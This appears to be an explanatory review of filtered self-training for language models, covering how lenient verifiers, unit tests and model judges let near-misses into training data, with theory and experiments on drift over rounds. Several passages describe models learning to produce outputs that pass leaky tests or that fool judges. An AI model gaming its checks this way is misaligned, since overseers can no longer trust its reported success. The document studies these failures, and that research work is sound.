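# Do lenient filters loosen the standard of success over rounds of self-training?

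## How filtered self-training works and what it would mean for its standard to drift

Filtered self-training improves an AI model using its own output. The model attempts a large set of tasks, a filter keeps the attempts that seem to succeed, and developers train the model on those attempts. They then repeat this cycle, called a round, with the improved model. The filter may be a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, a suite of software tests, a second model that judges the attempts, or a vote among the model's own answers. This method is cheaper than paying skilled people to write worked solutions, which they do slowly, while a model can write thousands for any task whose result a machine can check.

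Some filters mistakenly accept near-misses, attempts that come close to the intended standard but fail it. The next model learns from those near-misses and then writes the next batch of attempts, so the standard may slip a little with every round. Several different processes could be described as this kind of slippage, and they show up differently in the data.

### One round on one task

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The filter is three unit tests, short programs that each call the function on a list and compare its result with the expected one. The three lists are [1, 2, 3], [10, 5, 7] and [4, 9]. The model writes eight attempts, and the filter accepts those that pass all three tests.

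Two of the eight programs sort the list and return the next-to-last item, which is wrong when the largest number appears twice. On [3, 5, 5], for example, they return 5 instead of 3. No test list contains a repeated number, so both programs pass. Another program is correct but too slow for the test machine's time limit, so it fails. Finding these grading errors requires a reference check, a more trustworthy test of success that isn't used in training. Here it might be a hundred further tests with a generous time limit.

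| | Filter accepts | Filter rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the reference check | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Fails the reference check | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The two faulty programs that pass are false positives, and the slow correct one is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the filter accepts (two of five, 40%). The pass rate is the share of all attempts that the filter accepts (four of eight, 50%). The true success rate is the share of all attempts that meet the reference check (three of eight, 37.5%). Precision is the share of accepted attempts that are true successes (two of four, 50%). Developers without a reference check see only one of these figures, the pass rate.

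The new model is trained on the four accepted programs, two of which are faulty but not marked as such. Suppose, for simplicity, that it reproduces this mix exactly. (Real training moves a model only part of the way and blends lessons from many tasks.) In round two it writes four correct programs and four with the duplicate bug. If the time limit again rejects one correct program, the filter accepts seven of the eight. The pass rate rises from 50% to 88%. The true success rate also rises, to 50%, so the model is better, but precision falls to three in seven, or 43%. The false-positive rate goes from 40% to 100% even though the tests have not changed, because the model's only remaining failures are ones the tests cannot catch. Since the false-positive rate depends on the attempts as much as on the filter, it is a poor gauge, on its own, of whether a filter has loosened.

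The example is close to practice. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and compared those tests with an extended suite of about 105 per task. The models wrote eight attempts at a time. Zhang points out that a weak suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time it appears, so the error does not average out as random noise would.

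*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete loop in which a model wrote whole video games from one-paragraph briefs. In each round, the model wrote eight candidates for each of 111 training briefs. The filter kept at most two candidates per brief that launched without errors in the game engine, and the researchers added these to a pool of reference games. The accepted sets grew from 67 games to 123 and then 186. Each round trained a new model from the original base model, so earlier rounds could affect it only through the accepted games, including any near-misses that passed the filter.

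### Where the method came from

Self-training dates back to the 1960s, but the modern loop draws more on expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed on the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A fast neural network, the apprentice, played against itself to produce positions. A slow search, the expert, looked ahead from each position to find a stronger move. The network trained to imitate the search, and the improved network then guided a better search. The search could misjudge a move, but the rules of Hex determine who wins, so the loop had an exact standard of success.

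*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) brought filtered self-training to language models. It asked a model to write out its reasoning before answering, kept the reasoning whenever the final answer was right, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process. Because the filter checks only the final answer, a blind guess passes one time in five on one of the test sets, which has five choices per question, and the reasoning before the guess passes too. The model learned nothing from failed attempts, so training stalled on problems it could not solve. To address this, *STaR* showed the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it.

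Three variants followed in 2023. One was rejection sampling, in which developers draw several attempts per task and train only on those the filter accepts. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) did a single round of this in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled up to 100 solutions per school mathematics question and discarded those with wrong answers or wrong arithmetic. Training on the rest raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%.

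In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) worked on translation, which has no answer key, and filtered outputs by a learned reward model's score. They raised the threshold in steps, up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward model's scores kept rising when they generated and filtered a second batch, but human ratings were highest after one batch. The filter's score can therefore diverge from a more trusted measure even while the threshold rises.

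Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified ReST to a pass-or-fail filter, retrained the base model in each round and called the result ReST-EM. Their gains shrank after a couple of rounds, which they attributed to possible overfitting on a small set of problems. They also tried STaR's method of showing the model the answer, which produced substantially more solutions that had a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

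### A filter is not a reward

All of these language-model methods use the verdict to choose training examples. Reinforcement learning uses it as a reward, and the difference matters most for rejected attempts. In GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, the model writes a group of attempts at one task, and each attempt gets a weight. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, give the formula, which apart from a small constant is

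weight = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with positive weight more likely and attempts with negative weight less likely. In round one of the programming example, four attempts earn 1 and four earn 0, so the weights are +1 and −1. The buggy programs get +1, while the slow correct program, which rejection sampling would only have left out, gets −1. In round two, seven of the eight attempts are accepted and get about +0.38 each. The rejected one gets about −2.65, so training pushes strongly against a correct program. If all eight attempts receive the same verdict, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

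Zhou and colleagues compared the effects of false positives and false negatives on competitive programming problems. Under rejection sampling, with the number of training examples held fixed, hiding three quarters of the correct solutions made no measurable difference to performance on new problems (−0.03 percentage points), while replacing a quarter of the examples with wrong programs lowered it by 1.58 points. They then switched to reinforcement learning with GRPO and corrupted a quarter of the verdicts in one direction at a time. The model's attempts during training, scored by the uncorrupted tests, averaged 0.696 with clean verdicts, 0.629 with false positives and 0.608 with false negatives, so false negatives now did more harm. The difference on new problems was in the same direction but too uncertain to be strong evidence. Still, a finding that only lenience does harm in rejection sampling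 cannot be assumed to hold for reinforcement learning.

What counts as a round also differs between methods. Singh and colleagues note that ReST-EM samples a whole dataset from a fixed model, while standard reinforcement learning keeps updating the model and sampling from the latest version. In standard reinforcement learning, drift over "rounds" therefore means drift over hundreds of small steps. Some methods mix the two approaches. In *ReST-RL* (2025), an accepted attempt supplies only a starting point, and the model writes the rest anew under GRPO.

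### Three claims that need different evidence

The mildest claim is that a lenient filter has a constant leak. It admits about the same share of failures every round, so the model learns somewhat less from each batch than it would from a clean one, but the damage per round does not grow. The programming example behaves like this once the time limit is removed. Correct programs and programs with the duplicate bug then always pass, so their proportions don't change and precision stays at 60% in every round. It would be evidence of a constant leak if a reference check on each round's accepted attempts found the same precision in round five as in round one, while a matched run with a strict filter did better by a roughly steady margin per round.

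A more worrying claim is that near-misses build up even when the rule stays the same. If the time limit is restored and stops one correct program in four from round two on, correct programs pass a little less often than buggy ones, and the disadvantage compounds. Precision falls from 50% to 43% to 36%. The pass rate keeps rising slowly, while the true success rate rises at first and then falls. Near-misses could also build up because they are easier to write or learn than correct solutions. The evidence for this kind of buildup is that precision falls on the same tasks while the filter still gives old attempts the same verdicts as before.

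The filter's rule can also change. This can happen when developers retrain the judge on the loop's own output, as in *ReST-MCTS* (2024), which uses rewards inferred in one round to refine the reward model for the next. It can also happen when the model is its own judge, since every update to the model then changes the judge. Other filters change by design because they grade attempts relative to one another. Gulcehre and colleagues describe one such method, RAFT, whose threshold is a fixed quantile of the current samples' scores, so the same attempt can pass in a weak batch and fail in a strong one. GRPO's comparison within a group does not have this effect when rewards are pass-or-fail, because an accepted attempt never falls below its group's average. It does have this effect when rewards give partial credit, since a program that passes two of three tests earns a positive weight if the others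 in its group pass only one.

Researchers can check whether a filter's rule has changed by saving a set of early attempts and grading them again with each later version of the filter. If attempts that once failed now pass, the rule has loosened. The rule can also tighten. A filter that grades on a curve gets harder to pass as the model improves, and ReST raised its threshold by design.

Standard drift here means either that near-misses build up over rounds or that the rule for accepting answers loosens. It does not include a filter that lets errors through at a constant rate. Existing experiments bear on all three possibilities. They include rejection sampling with strict and lenient filters, reinforcement learning with fixed checkers that accept wrong answers, and loops in which the model judges its own work.

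### Why harder tasks can look like drift

The mix of tasks usually changes between rounds. In the game-writing loop of Zhou and colleagues, the accepted games covered 48 of the 111 briefs in the first round, 77 in the second and 101 in the third, so later batches included briefs for which earlier models had produced no accepted games. Other systems change the mix deliberately. The method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) selects tasks of medium difficulty based on the model's current success rate, so different tasks qualify as the model changes.

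Harder tasks lower precision even if neither the filter nor the model changes, because more of the attempts are failures. For example, a filter might accept every correct attempt and 10% of failed ones. On easy tasks, where 80 attempts in 100 are correct, it accepts those 80 and 2 failures, for a precision of 98%. On hard tasks, where 20 in 100 are correct, it accepts those 20 and 8 failures, and precision drops to 71%.

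Model judges add to the effect. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models as judges without an answer key. The judges recognized fewer correct solutions as problems got harder, while their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi quote that paper as finding that judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% on the easiest. If the imaginary filter also rejected half the correct attempts on hard tasks, its precision there would fall to 56%. Anyone comparing the work accepted in an early round and a late one would see more errors in the late round and might well conclude that the judge had become more lenient.

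The same experiments also found that stronger models made errors that were harder for the judges to catch. If a model's mistakes become more convincing as it trains, near-misses really can accumulate under a fixed rule. However, the experiments compared different models and did not follow one model through successive rounds.

Separating these explanations requires measuring precision on a fixed set of tasks across rounds, or at least recording task difficulty alongside precision. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) does the latter in a loop where the model supplies its own answer labels. It reports the accuracy of the labels and the average difficulty of the selected problems in each round. Both rose, which is the opposite of what drift would produce.

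## What mathematical models predict over many rounds

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows when a lenient filter should cause drift. The model's initial attempts are 30% correct, 20% near-misses and 50% gross errors. All three filters below reject every gross error. As in the programming example, each new model reproduces exactly the mix of attempts that the filter accepted. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts in each round.

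| Filter | What it accepts | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | All correct attempts, all near-misses | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Selective | All correct attempts, half the near-misses | 30 | 75 | 86 | 92 | 96 | 98 |
| Lopsided | 80% of correct attempts, all near-misses | 30 | 55 | 49 | 43 | 38 | 33 |

Out of 100 attempts in round one, the lenient filter accepts the 30 correct ones and all 20 near-misses, so the next model's attempts are 60% correct and 40% near-misses. Both kinds always pass in later rounds, so the mix stays the same. This is the constant leak described earlier. With the selective filter, the near-misses eventually disappear.

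Only the lopsided filter produces drift. Success jumps in round two because the gross errors are gone, then falls to 28% by round seven, lower than at the start. The pass rate climbs from 44% to about 93% in round six. It climbs similarly with the selective filter, from 40% to 99%, so a rising pass rate does not distinguish the two loops. The lopsided filter is stricter than the lenient one because it rejects everything the lenient filter rejects plus some correct work, and this extra strictness causes the drift.

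In general, each round multiplies the ratio of near-misses to correct attempts by

(share of near-misses accepted) / (share of correct attempts accepted).

The lopsided filter passes near-misses 1.25 times as often as correct work (1/0.8). Near-misses may also be easier to learn, perhaps because they are shorter or closer to what the model already writes, which would further increase their share. If training reproduced near-misses 20% more readily than correct work, the ratio of near-misses to correct work would grow by 8% per round even under a filter that accepted all correct work and 90% of near-misses, since 0.9 × 1.2 is 1.08. Leniency therefore loosens the standard progressively only if near-misses also pass more readily than correct work or are easier to learn.

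Both conditions are plausible. Some of the model judges described earlier rejected about half of the correct answers to the hardest problems. They would meet the condition on passing if they accepted more than half of the near-misses.

### Small advantages compound

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a more general version of this result. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which offers a user four pictures and lets the user enlarge a favorite. The favorites end up in public datasets, and developers train later generators on them. In the mathematical model, a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward, a number for how much users like it. The next model learns only from the picks. When K is very large, one round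 comes to

new probability of an output = old probability × e^r / (average of e^r over all outputs).

The same factor applies every round, so small differences in reward compound. If one output's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by about 10% in one round and by a factor of about 22,000 in a hundred rounds. Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of e^r rises every round as long as rewards vary. In the long run, the model produces only the highest-reward outputs among those it could produce at the start, in the same proportions to one another as at the start.

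For example, the lenient filter gives correct attempts and near-misses the same top reward, so they keep their original ratio of 30 to 20 forever. If near-misses scored even slightly higher, correct attempts would eventually vanish.

A filter can give some outputs such an advantage unintentionally. Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, generating 50,000 images per round and keeping 2,500. When they rewarded a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds, as expected. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class. This rule doesn't explicitly favor any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares grew increasingly unequal.

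In these results, the rule stays fixed while the model changes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the rule change too, with users' preferences shifting a little each round toward the average of the model's current output. They prove that a loop with no outside data can converge on any kind of output that starts with a large enough advantage, and that the preferences converge with it. In their CIFAR-10 runs, an initial preference for airplanes raised the airplane share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats made cats dominate instead. These runs give limited evidence about the effect of a changing rule, because Ferbach and colleagues had already found the same collapse with a fixed preference for airplanes, and the collapse persisted when Wei and colleagues varied how fast preferences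 adapted. The theory adds that nothing in the loop pulls the preferences back to where they began.

### Tolerance sets the speed and bias sets the destination

Near-misses usually come in degrees, and a filter usually has some tolerance. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyze that kind of filter in linear regression, where a model predicts a number y from a list of inputs x using a list of coefficients θ. The true coefficients are θ*. In each round the current model generates data points, the filter (which they call a verifier) discards some, and the next model fits its coefficients to the rest. The filter accepts a point when

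|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

Here xᵀθ_c is the answer the filter's coefficients would give, ‖x‖ is the size of the input, and σ_c is an allowance for random noise. Yi and colleagues call θ_c the verifier's "knowledge center", and its distance from θ* is the filter's bias. The radius r is the tolerance, and a small r makes the filter selective. Yi and colleagues assume that θ* lies within r of θ_c, so the filter always allows for the true coefficients.

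Their proof reduces the problem to estimating a single number. Suppose the true value is 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the filter accepts anything between −1 and 3, and batches are large enough for chance not to matter. When the model is centered on the true value, 84% of its outputs pass. The filter cuts off more low values than high ones, so the accepted values average 0.28. The next model is centered on that average, and its accepted values average 0.47. In the round after that, the average reaches 0.60. The estimate drifts away from the true value even though the filter accepts that value. The drift stops at 1, the midpoint of the accepted range, where the filter trims both sides equally.

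The estimate converges from any starting point because each round is a contraction, meaning that any two different estimates end the round closer together than they began. With the noise variance set to 1, the distance to the midpoint is multiplied each round by the variance left after trimming, which is always below 1. Near the midpoint, this factor is about 0.29 for a filter that accepts values within 1 of the midpoint, 0.77 for within 2, and 0.97 for within 3. All three filters lead to the midpoint, but the widest needs about 26 rounds to halve the remaining distance, while the narrowest more than halves it in one.

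That is the content of Theorem 4.1. For some constant ρ below 1, after k rounds,

average squared distance from θ_c ≤ ρ^(2k) × (starting squared distance) + sampling noise,

and the sampling noise dies away if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Tolerance changes the speed and bias changes the destination. On this model, making a well-centered filter more lenient delays improvement without reversing it, and making a badly centered filter stricter only gets the model to the wrong answer sooner.

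Yi and colleagues also prove that the estimate drifts without bound if the filter has a limit on only one side. This is the clearest case in this literature of such drift under a filter that never changes. With an upper limit and no lower one, the accepted values always average less than the current model's output, so each round lowers the estimate, though by a smaller amount each time. A rule that penalized long answers but never short ones might behave this way.

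A biased filter can still help at first. Yi and colleagues split the error after one round into parts:

error = synthetic variance + verification variance + verification bias.

Synthetic variance comes from random variation in the generated sample and shrinks as the sample grows. Verification variance is the part of the first model's estimation error that remains after filtering removes implausible points. Verification bias is the pull toward θ_c. A first model fitted to very little real data has a lot of estimation error to remove, so it can improve overall despite this bias. In the single-number case, with a tolerance of about 2 and plenty of generated data, one round helps a model that started from 100 real data points only if the filter shifts the average by less than roughly 0.06 standard deviations. The limit falls to about 0.006 for a model that started from 10,000 points, because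 that model has less estimation error to remove.

In one of three tests, Yi and colleagues simulated regression over 60 rounds with a filter whose bias was 1. The estimates converged on the filter's center rather than the true coefficients, and they converged faster when r was smaller. This confirms the mathematics in the setting it was built for.

The second test is more informative. A small image generator was trained on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, then retrained for 40 rounds on its own output. A separate network served as the filter, rating how real each image looked, and only the top 10% for each digit were kept. The best filtered model reached a Fréchet Inception Distance (a standard measure of image quality on which lower is better) of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a filter, quality deteriorated badly. With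 filters trained on fewer real images, quality plateaued early or declined. Filtering did not improve a generator that started from all 60,000 images, which fits the point about strong starting models.

A second measure, of how well the generator accounts for unseen real digits, improved only for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111 against 92 for the full-data generator (lower is better). The images kept getting sharper over the same rounds. Yi and colleagues attribute this to a filter that emphasizes how realistic an image looks. The theory predicts this pattern for a mild bias, and developers tracking only image quality would have missed the decline.

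In the third test, a small language model wrote summaries of news articles from the XSUM collection, and the filter kept the 12.5% that shared the most words with human-written summaries. Scores rose over the early rounds and leveled off by the end of round 15, while training without the filter brought no improvement. The filter and the final test used the same word-overlap score, so this test could not have revealed a biased filter. The digit and summary filters also kept a fixed fraction of each batch, so they judged each output relative to the rest of its batch, whereas the theorem concerns a fixed tolerance.

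### How leaky a filter can be

Another group of results asks how often a filter can be wrong, and ignores how far its mistakes are from the truth. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study one round of a simple task in which a model sorts data points into two classes and a filter discards some of its labels. Let φ be the share of correct labels that the filter keeps and ψ the share of wrong labels that it keeps. With unlimited data, a new classifier trained on the rest is perfect if the labeling model's error rate is below

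p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and wrong about everything if the error rate is above it. A little algebra gives a plainer condition: the filter must keep more correct labels than wrong ones, so its precision must exceed 50%. The cliff at that point depends on there being only two possible labels and unlimited data, so that the majority wins outright.

They tested this on a task with near-misses. A network predicted the eigenvalues of a matrix, a set of numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. Its answers came within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time and within 2% 66.9% of the time, so nearly half of them missed the 1% standard but met the 2% one. The filters in the experiment accepted every answer within 1%, plus a random share of the failures, regardless of how far off they were.

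Training a new network on 10 million unfiltered answers made it worse than the old one, while using a perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. The new network matched the old one at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a filter that accepts roughly 54% of failures. Only about a third of the accepted answers were then correct. The 50% rule predicts that breaking even requires a filter that accepts no more than about 25% of failures, so the filter could be more lenient than the rule predicts. This is mildly reassuring about one round in which failures are accepted at random, but it doesn't show what a 2% tolerance would do over ten rounds.

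Feng and colleagues also found that a more capable model is not always a better filter. Llama-3 wrote better news summaries than Llama-2, but when each model selected from Llama-2's summaries, training on Llama-2's picks worked better. Training on Llama-3's picks worked about as well as training on randomly chosen summaries.

### The J index in reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a condition that depends on a single number. Take one task, and let p be the share of the model's attempts that are wrong. The filter accepts a share TPR of correct attempts (the true-positive rate) and a share FPR of wrong ones. With a reward of 1 for accepted attempts and 0 for the rest, the average reward is

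TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p.

GRPO, the algorithm introduced earlier, subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation σ. A correct attempt therefore gets an expected weight of (TPR − average)/σ, and a wrong one gets (FPR − average)/σ. The average cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the gap between them is J/σ, where

J = TPR − FPR.

Statisticians call J Youden's index. Gupta and Joshi note that the same factor turns up in other analyses of noisy rewards, including some that predate language-model training. Following the gap through the training update gives an equation for how p changes over time:

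rate of change of p = −(learning rate) × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Wrong attempts die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero, while nothing changes on average if it is zero. Rad and colleagues use the phrase "rate, not fate" for the positive case, where, by this equation, a leaky filter only slows training down and the end point is the same as with a perfect filter.

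Rejection sampling has the same boundary. When there are only two kinds of attempt, each round multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct attempts by FPR/TPR, which is below 1 exactly when J is above zero. But filters with the same J can reduce this ratio at very different speeds. A filter that accepts 30% of correct attempts and no wrong ones has a J of 0.3 and removes every wrong attempt in one round. A filter that accepts every correct attempt and 70% of wrong ones also has a J of 0.3, but it cuts the ratio by only 30% per round. This helps explain why false positives hurt so much more than false negatives in the rejection-sampling experiments of Zhou and colleagues. They also ran a comparison with fixed numbers of accepted examples and training updates. Replacing a quarter of the correct examples with copies of the others caused no measurable loss, while replacing them with wrong examples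 lowered performance by 2.57 percentage points.

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran the real unit tests and then flipped the verdicts at random to reach a chosen J. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 training steps. The model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate validation problems before training.

| J | Wrong attempts accepted | Correct attempts rejected | Solved after training |
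|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

As predicted, training helped at every positive J, did almost nothing at zero and badly damaged the model below zero. A J of −0.1 should change the model slowly, yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points, while a J of +0.3 raised it by only two or three. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models write longer answers, which the software cuts off and scores as zero, and that this would lower the effective J further.

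The claim about the final level remains untested. After 1,410 steps the noisy runs were still well short of the clean one, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would end. Their own analysis also limits the claim. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and p then settles where the penalty and the reward balance. That point depends on J, so a leaky filter lowers the final level as well as the speed of learning.

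The two runs at a J of 0.3 show that the kind of error matters too. False positives did more harm than false negatives, which is the reverse of what Zhou and colleagues found with the same algorithm. The equation offers a way to reconcile them. For a given J, the errors that produce the larger σ slow training more, and working this out gives a crossover at a success rate of 50%. False positives are the costlier error for a model that fails most of the time, and false negatives for one that mostly succeeds. Qwen2.5-3B started at about 13%, while the attempts in Zhou and colleagues' clean runs averaged about 0.70. Zhou and colleagues give a related explanation for their own result: a group in which every attempt already passes contains no failure for a false positive to flip. (Rad and colleagues instead cite the theory's late-stage rates, but those favor a filter with no false negatives, which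 is the one that did worse.)

### Assumptions that fail in practice

The calculation behind "rate, not fate" assumes that the filter's mistakes are random, so every wrong program is equally likely to pass, whatever is wrong with it. Rad and colleagues met this assumption in their experiments by flipping verdicts independently. Real filters tend to repeat the same mistake, as the unit tests did with the duplicate bug, and a model can learn to produce more of whatever passes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in arithmetic experiments that such systematic false positives could stall or collapse training, depending on the pattern of errors rather than their overall rate.

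Systematic mistakes also make J change from round to round. In round one of the lopsided filter, most wrong attempts are gross errors, only 29% of wrong attempts pass, and J is 0.51. By round two, as in the programming example, the filter accepts every remaining failure, and J is −0.20. A developer who measured J only in round one would conclude that the filter was safe. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may change during training and leave the experiments to future work. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) predict a floor below which errors in such loops do not fall. They also measured one judge that accepted 12% of a small model's wrong answers and 55% of a larger model's.

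Even a J of zero may not be neutral. Zhang cites earlier work in which completely random rewards produced large gains on a mathematics test, as a side effect of how GRPO limits the size of its updates.

The equations in Rad and colleagues' model and in the three-filter example also assume that kinds of attempt can become more or less common but no new kind can appear, and that what happens on one task has no effect on another. Real training changes one set of weights that serves every task, which is how the model in the Python experiments improved on problems it had not trained on. Good habits from well-tested tasks might therefore displace near-misses on poorly tested ones, or a shortcut that passes weak tests might spread to other tasks. These models cannot predict which effect is larger.

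The most pessimistic results assume that the model learns only from its own filtered output, and a steady supply of outside data changes them. If 10% of every training batch in the lopsided example were known correct work, the true success rate would stop falling at 50%. At 20%, the near-misses would eventually disappear. Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing in reference data every round keeps the model within a fixed distance of that data, provided the curated share is small enough, which means under a quarter when there are four candidates per pick. In their CIFAR-10 test, with curated images making up a third of the mix, the class shares stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before leveling off.

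How much outside data a loop needs depends on how strongly the filter selects. Wei and colleagues found that with 90% real images, each class's share stayed near 10%, whichever class users favored at first. With 80% real images, four classes that they wanted to protect ended between 9.7% and 11.3%, and with 50% they fell to between 5.9% and 7.7%. Their theorem gives no practical guidance on the amount, because at the selection strength they used, its condition would permit only about one curated image in ten billion. When the filter is misleading, a small amount of real data may not help much. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, simulated attackers corrupting the selection step and found that adding a limited amount of real data failed to protect the generator.

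## Rejection-sampling experiments with strict and lenient filters

In the mathematical models, a lenient filter causes drift only if near-misses pass more readily than correct work or are easier to learn. A direct test would take two loops that differ only in their filters and run them for several rounds. Zhou and colleagues ran the closest experiments, but they used a strict filter for three rounds and lenient filters for only one.

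### Games that launch and games that only open

In the game-writing loop, the strict filter accepted only games that launched without errors. The lenient filter checked only that the engine could open the project and quit, which it usually can even when the game's scripts are unreadable. The starting model wrote 888 games for the training briefs. The lenient filter accepted 887 of them, but only 73 of those launched without errors.

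Zhou and colleagues then tested the trained models on 25 briefs from four genres that they had kept out of training.

| Model | Games that launch cleanly | Briefs with a clean launch in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 8.8% | 84% |
| Strict filter, round 1 | 13.6% | 88% |
| Strict filter, round 2 | 30.9% | 100% |
| Strict filter, round 3 | 42.2% | 100% |
| Lenient filter, round 1 | 8.6% | 84% |
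| Duplicated reference games | 5.6% | 84% |

In round one, each filter supplied 67 games, which were added to 111 reference games to form the training set. Of the 67 games that passed the lenient filter, 54 did not launch, so broken games made up about 30% of that training set. The last row is a control in which 67 duplicates of reference games replaced the model's own. It did worse than no self-training, so extra training data alone does not explain the gain under the strict filter. Repeating the strict loop with three different training seeds gave a similar climb, to 13.3%, 26.4% and 43.7%. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters rose from 3.5% to 17.0% after three strict rounds, and to about 4.7% after one lenient round.

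The accepted games also became better training data. Zhou and colleagues compared training on the first model's games with training on the same number of a later model's games, written for the same briefs. The model trained on the later games produced games that launched 22.4% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the model trained on the earlier ones.

The theory suggests that the lenient row is not the first step of a decline. A filter that accepts practically everything gives broken games no advantage over working ones, and the model trained with it launched games about as often as before. A second lenient round would presumably leave that rate unchanged too. This would be the extreme case of a constant leak, in which self-training produces no improvement. The result is little evidence about a filter that rejects gross errors but accepts near-misses.

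The strict filter may be more informative here because it is also lenient in one respect, since it checks that a game launches but not that it is the game the brief asked for. Zhou and colleagues had a separate judge check this from the brief and the game's code, and kept its verdicts out of training. The number of games per hundred that both launched and followed the brief rose from 5.0 before self-training to 7.4, 12.4 and 14.4 after the first, second and third rounds. But the share of launched games that followed the brief fell from 57% to 54%, 40% and 34%, calculated by dividing these figures by the launch rates in the table.

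So the filter's rule stayed fixed and true successes became more common, yet precision fell in every round. A buildup of near-misses could produce this pattern, but so could other things, and Zhou and colleagues do not make this comparison. Later models launched games for briefs on which earlier models had failed, and those briefs may be harder to follow. The judge is also imperfect. In all 25 trials it rejected a dummy game that ignored the brief, but it passed only 19 of the 25 reference games. The division also assumes that the judged games were representative of the rest. The judge's verdicts on each brief would help to distinguish a real buildup from a change in which briefs had games that launched.

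### Near-misses on programming problems

The second set of experiments used introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems with unit tests. The starting model, a lightly trained Qwen3-4B, solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems on the first try. It wrote eight programs for each of 1,500 training problems, and Zhou and colleagues assembled three training sets of 1,300 programs each. The table shows the effect of one round of training on each set, in percentage points, averaged over eight training seeds.

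| Programs in the training set | Solved on first try | Solved within eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every test | +5.15 | +3.32 |
| Pass at least half the tests, but not all | +2.11 | −0.46 |
| Have valid syntax, but fail at least one test | −0.10 | −3.16 |

The middle row shows that training only on near-misses produced a surprisingly large share of the gain from training on correct programs, about 40%. A model can still learn how to read the input and most of the right method from a program that mishandles one edge case. But the model did not solve more problems within eight tries, so the near-misses seem to have made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

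A real lenient filter would accept the correct programs too. When Zhou and colleagues tested a fairly realistic one, which accepted every program that passed at least half the tests, the strict filter's lead after one round was 0.98 points instead of 3.04, although it still led with every seed.

Even the strict filter here probably accepts some wrong programs. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *HARDTESTGEN* that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. The share is probably lower on introductory problems, but "correct" in these experiments means only that a program passed the available tests. The held-out problems come from the same collection, so some of the measured gain may come from wrong programs that pass because of the same gaps in the tests.

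A second strict round added another 2.6 points on a subset of 150 held-out problems. The number of training problems with at least one accepted program rose from 527 to 660. The lenient sets did not get a second round, so these results measure the loss from leniency in a single round but don't show whether that loss grows in later rounds.

### What a wrong example costs

To measure that harm more exactly, Zhou and colleagues built training sets with a chosen precision by replacing some of the correct programs with failing programs for the same problems. They kept the total at 1,300 programs. The last column shows what the gain would be if it were proportional to precision.

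| Precision | Gain in points | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.39 | 7.4 |
| 0.875 | 6.32 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 5.37 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.59 | 3.7 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.8 |

Halving a filter's precision almost exactly halved the gain. Two real filters, which accepted programs that passed at least 25% or 50% of the tests, had precisions of 0.44 and 0.58. Their gains were also within 0.10 points of being proportional to precision.

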